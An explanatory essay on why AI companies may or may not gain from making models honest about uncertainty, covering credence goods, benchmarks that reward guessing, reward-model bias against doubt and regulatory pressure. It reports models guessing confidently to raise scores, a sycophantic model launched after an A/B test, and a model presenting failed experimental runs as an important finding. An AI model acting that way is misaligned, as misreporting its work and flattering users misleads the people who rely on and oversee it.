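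Suppose a user has time to check 40 answers from the model that got 70 of 100 right. If the model gives only a general disclaimer, the user has to pick 40 at random and will find about 12 of the 30 mistakes. If it instead marks 40 answers as doubtful, and 24 of the mistakes are among them, the user can find all 24 by checking the marked answers. That is twice as many mistakes found for the same amount of work, even though the model is no more accurate.

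The wording should also make checking easier. "I'm not sure whether the daily limit is lower for people with liver disease, so ask a pharmacist about that" tells the reader what to ask and whom, while "Consult a professional" at the end of every medical answer adds no information. Because the Arena studies count both kinds of sentence as tentative, the average penalty may combine a larger one for empty disclaimers with a smaller one, or even a reward, for specific doubts.

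Showing uncertainty in more detail isn't always better, though. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared ways of showing people which parts of an answer were uncertain. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors, possibly because the unmarked words seemed to have been checked. Marking the whole answer as uncertain didn't have that effect, but it made people less confident in their own final decisions.

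Marking uncertain relations, such as a doubtful link between two facts, led people to click on fewer sources and search the web less. They said they relied more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. The calculation about checking 40 answers assumes that the user will check them, but some kinds of marking seem to make that less likely.

Relying on a model's warnings instead of checking its answers makes sense only if the model usually gives a warning when it is wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a user who checks only the answers a model marks as doubtful will still miss the mistakes it states confidently.

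## What does an AI company gain by making its models more honest?

An AI company gains from making its models more honest mainly when its customers find out about wrong answers. Businesses that check a model's work and programmers whose code breaks do find out, so a company that sells to them has a good commercial reason to make its models guess less. People who ask about law or nutrition often never find out, so a confident guess can be worth more to the company than an honest "I don't know", even if it is much less useful to the person who asked.

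### Quality that buyers can't check

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer can't fully judge its quality even after using it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). Most purchases are easier to judge. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the examples of petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they learn about by drinking it. But after paying for a repair, a customer may still wonder whether the work was necessary, or whether the mechanic did it at all (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

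Users can easily judge some of an assistant's answers, such as a joke or a program that has to run. A contract clause is closer to a credence good, because its flaws may not show until a dispute years later. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You? (2025)* applies the same idea to billing, where developers who pay by the token struggle to verify how many tokens they used.

Sellers tend to underinvest in quality that buyers can't see. If a company spends a million dollars reducing mistakes that nobody notices, it can't charge more and wins no customers. A rival that spends the same money on speed or a friendlier tone may win some.

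### When guessing pays

Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 20 out of 100 questions. If it guesses, it gets 4 right and 16 wrong. If it abstains, users get 20 refusals. Suppose also that a right guess earns the company 1 point of goodwill, a refusal costs it 1, and a wrong answer costs it 5 if the user notices and nothing otherwise. If users notice a share *d* of the errors, the company's totals are:

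guessing: 4 − (5 × 16 × *d*) = 4 − 80*d*

abstaining: −20

Abstaining is better for the company when 80*d* is more than 24, which means users have to notice more than 30% of the errors.

If users notice only 20% of the errors, the company loses 12 points when the model guesses and 20 when it abstains, so the company does better with a model that guesses. But an unnoticed error may harm the user as much as a noticed one. In that case, users lose 76 points when the model guesses and 20 when it abstains. The company's choice is bad for its users because the company loses nothing from errors they don't notice.

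The 30% threshold depends on the assumed costs:

| Change to the example | Share of errors users must notice |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| A noticed error costs 10 instead of 5 | 15% |
| A refusal costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 17.5% |
| A refusal costs 2 instead of 1 | 55% |
| A right guess is worth 2 instead of 1 | 35% |

The most important factor is how much a refusal annoys users compared with a mistake they catch. The value of a lucky guess matters much less. If a noticed error loses less than 1.5 points, the company benefits from guessing even when users notice every error. A company can lower the threshold by making refusals more useful, for example by having the model explain what it knows and where to find the rest.

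### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks identify every wrong answer but penalize it no more than a blank one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the team's theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong scoring discourages this. An answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. If the model in the example gets the other 80 questions right, guessing raises its score from 80 to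 84.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each answer on a scale. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and charging it *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. Answering is then worthwhile if its average score is above zero:

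*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives:

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0

The left side simplifies to *p* − *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. With a 75% threshold, the 20 guesses in the example would score 4 − 48 = −44, so the model should abstain. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

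Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had four models answer 4,326 factual questions, with and without a check. With the check, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table converts the published scores into right and wrong answers per 100 questions, give or take one for rounding.

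| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check kept 30 wrong answers from GPT-5's users, but also 7 right ones. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show just the loss of those 7. When the team told the models that an abstention would earn half a point, equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, all four models scored higher with the check than without it. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that answered no questions would have scored higher.

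This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, because it puts much of the blame on tests that other people wrote. OpenAI chooses its own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers even if public benchmarks don't. But a company that did this alone might look worse than its rivals when it released a model.

### Few tests have changed

Only some benchmarks score a wrong answer below an abstention. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), four of the most widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still give no credit for abstaining. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It subtracts four points per error, which raises the threshold to 80%. The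 products aren't told about the penalty, because the test measures how they behave as sold.

Telling a model to answer only when its chance of being right meets a threshold may not be enough to make it comply. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a 75% threshold, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have increased. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them how likely an answer was to be right.

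A 91% abstention rate is also far too high for these models. When they had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so they abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly.

Larger models may follow the rule better, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. In *I-CALM* (2026), rewarding GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini for abstaining lowered the share of their answers that were wrong, at every reward tested. Moon interprets those results to mean that the existence of a reward matters more than its size. If so, new scoring rules could make models abstain more often without making them much better at choosing when to abstain.

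### Pressure to sound sure

The scoring used in training can also penalise doubt. Companies often train models with a reward model, a program that predicts how good an answer is. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that they penalised expressions of uncertainty by an average of 9.4 to 30.6 percentage points. On one set of mathematics questions, four of the five scored a wrong answer that admitted doubt higher than a wrong answer that didn't in less than 6% of cases. A correction removed nearly all of the penalty, so companies whose reward models have this problem could fix it.

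Immediate user ratings have a similar effect, because a thumbs-up given seconds after an answer can reflect only the mistakes that the user spots at once. In the earlier example, *d* would be close to zero, and an A/B test would favour the model that guesses even if users would have preferred the other one a month later. A company may act on such results. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a sycophantic model after an A/B test had gone well.

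Engagement targets could add to the pressure to guess, because "I don't know" may end a conversation that a plausible guess would have continued. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders can't easily check this, partly because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

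Advertising makes a user's time more valuable to the company because each extra message can bring in money. With a flat subscription, an extra message uses computing power without adding revenue. Advertisers may also want the assistant to favour their products, and users would struggle to tell whether it did. The people Zou surveyed would have paid about $6 a month to avoid sponsored answers, but that doesn't show that sponsorship makes answers worse. A company could test this by comparing a model's answers to the same shopping questions with and without a sponsor.

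Benchmark scores come out at launch, but users may take months to discover a model's mistakes, so launch-day rankings favour models that guess. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. As Kalai and colleagues point out, its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained more. A user who compared only accuracy would have picked the less reliable model.

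### Customers who count mistakes

A business that checks every answer notices nearly all the errors. In the earlier example, a company selling to that business loses 76 points by guessing and 20 by abstaining. This is probably the strongest commercial reason to make a model honest. But these customers also count refusals, and may replace a support assistant that keeps sending people to human staff. They have the most reason to pay for a model that abstains when it would have been wrong and answers the rest of the time.

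Honesty also becomes more valuable when a model works as an agent, because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. It completes the task correctly only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If it flags half of its mistakes in time for someone to fix them, the success rate rises to 99% for each step and 61% for the task.

Agent benchmarks mostly don't reward agents for admitting what they don't know. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that when an instruction leaves out something important, an agent usually scores at least as well by guessing as by asking. It cites research which found that some graders give a zero both to an agent that leaks a credit card and to one that abstains. Buyers can't use those scores to tell a cautious agent from a dangerous one.

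AI companies also use their own models for programming and research, so a model's overconfident work harms their own staff too. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra presented failed runs as an important finding, and an AI company's researchers could lose weeks to a mistake like that. These researchers are experts, so they should catch more mistakes than most users do. But a company could protect its own staff with extra checks and still sell a model that guesses. A model that reports accurately on its own experiments may also still invent a date.

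Honesty also helps protect a company's reputation, which matters because a scandal over one product can hurt sales of the others. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* warns that smaller providers have less reputation to lose. Failures that people can see also damage reputation most. Users protested within days about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but a small, steady number of wrong answers about tenancy law is unlikely to make the news.

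### The FTC and the courts

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The 50-page demands to each company cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

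The inquiry seems to be mainly about safety incidents, and it may not lead to any penalty. Its request for marketing materials is most relevant to honesty. The FTC can investigate practices that may be unfair or deceptive, including misleading claims. A company that advertises its model as reliable while its own tests show that it often guesses would be taking a legal risk. The company could reduce that risk by improving the model, or by promising less and measuring less. A rule requiring every company to publish the same figures would remove the second option.

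Liability for harm would make errors more expensive for an AI company. In theory, a monopolist who is liable for insufficient treatment has no reason to cheat, whether or not customers can verify the quality, according to *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021). In the earlier example, if lawsuits raised the average penalty for a noticed error from 5 points to 20, the company would benefit from having its model abstain once users noticed 7.5% of errors.

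Someone who never learns that an answer was wrong won't sue. Liability should therefore most affect errors that cause serious, traceable harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine. It could also encourage general disclaimers, which may protect the company in court without helping users.

### What OpenAI says and what it releases

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) reorganises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. OpenAI also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage of the Spec quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI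 Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz found the new version similar in practice to the old one.

凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully meet the new Model Spec. OpenAI said the same about the previous version in March, when it released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals. It reports that newer models comply more often on these tests. Publishing the tests lets outsiders see what OpenAI checks, but they cover each rule with only a few examples, and OpenAI reports its own results.

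OpenAI has said that a right answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 research, OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. Yet on the AA-Omniscience questions that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 59% of the time, a higher rate than its predecessor's.

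OpenAI ranks each of those wrong answers as worse than an abstention. But guessing also produces some right answers, and the ranking doesn't specify how many wrong answers one right answer offsets, so nobody can say whether a 59% rate violates the company's standard. If OpenAI published a threshold, such as answering factual questions only when the model is more than 75% confident, outsiders could test whether its models followed it.

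Some of the promises also depend on which product a person uses. OpenAI has committed never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective. Its *Model Spec* (2025) encouraged developers who build on OpenAI's models to follow the same principles but didn't require it, and Mowshowitz reports that those principles are unchanged. Someone using another company's app may therefore be talking to an OpenAI model without that protection.

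### Will competition be enough?

Some leading models now guess much less, which is the best evidence that competition can reward honesty. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses, and OpenAI nearly halved its models' hallucination rate in a single generation. No law required either company to do this. Companies often sell the same model to businesses and consumers, so improvements that businesses demand can also reach consumers who would never have noticed the difference.

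AI models are also easier to test than mechanics, which should help buyers. Nobody can give one mechanic 6,000 identical cars with known faults, but an outside tester can measure a model's error rate by asking it that many questions with known answers. Buyers can look up that rate before they choose, even if no single user could measure it.

One argument against relying on competition is that buyers may not be able to tell whether a new seller is better than the old one. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model a market in which customers can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and show that some fraud always persists even though sellers compete. Their result applies only loosely to AI companies, which may know how often their models are wrong but usually don't know which answers are wrong. It still shows why switching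 between sellers doesn't punish bad quality if customers can't recognise it.

Being able to check what a seller delivered may not be enough either. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated credence-goods markets with AI models as both buyers and sellers. Even with verification, no buyer approached a seller, partly because most sellers set prices that made it more profitable to always provide the cheap treatment. Real users haven't stayed away from AI, so the simulation doesn't represent this market well, but it suggests that transparency works badly if low quality remains more profitable.

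Competition will probably reduce mistakes in coding and in work that businesses check. It is much less likely to reduce them in health, legal and personal advice, where users notice fewer errors and like being agreed with. How far the benefits spread will depend on whether companies keep selling everyone the same model or tune a separate one for consumers. OpenAI's hallucination rate rose again with its latest model, so the recent progress may not last.

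### Ways to make mistakes cost more

Companies could publish how many questions each model gets right, gets wrong and declines, broken down by subject and effort setting. All three numbers are necessary because a model could lower its error rate just by declining more questions. Moon recommends also reporting whether a model's decisions change with the stated threshold and which questions it chooses to answer. The questions would have to stay private and change regularly. Otherwise, companies could train their models to be cautious only on the test.

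Companies could also collect some of their user ratings later. Suppose users in the earlier example notice 10% of errors immediately and 40% within a month. If the company collects ratings immediately, guessing loses it 4 points and abstaining loses it 20, so an A/B test favours guessing. After a month, guessing loses it 28 points and the test favours abstaining. This would be cheap for a company that already runs such tests. But many users won't reply, some will have forgotten the answer, and those who never noticed a mistake will still rate the answer as correct.

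A company can reduce guessing without user feedback by running a separate program that withholds an answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Moon tested this on small models. The program guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more answers, which the models didn't do reliably on their own. But when Moon adjusted the confidence scores on one set of questions and applied them to another, the program did worse at a 75% threshold than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". A company would therefore need to adjust the program for different kinds of question. It could also set a higher threshold for questions about medicines than for film trivia, since users rarely state how sure they want the model to be.

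Audits of real conversations would catch mistakes that neither users nor benchmarks reveal. An auditor could have experts check a random sample of answers. If the error rate is about 5%, they would need to check roughly 1,800 answers to measure it to within one percentage point. At ten minutes each, that is about 300 hours of work, which a large AI company could easily afford.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because people dislike having humans read their conversations. The auditor could ask for volunteers, but volunteers might leave out their most sensitive questions, including many of the medical and legal ones where hidden errors matter most. An auditor chosen and paid by the AI company would also have the same conflict of interest as Arena, which sells services to the companies it ranks.
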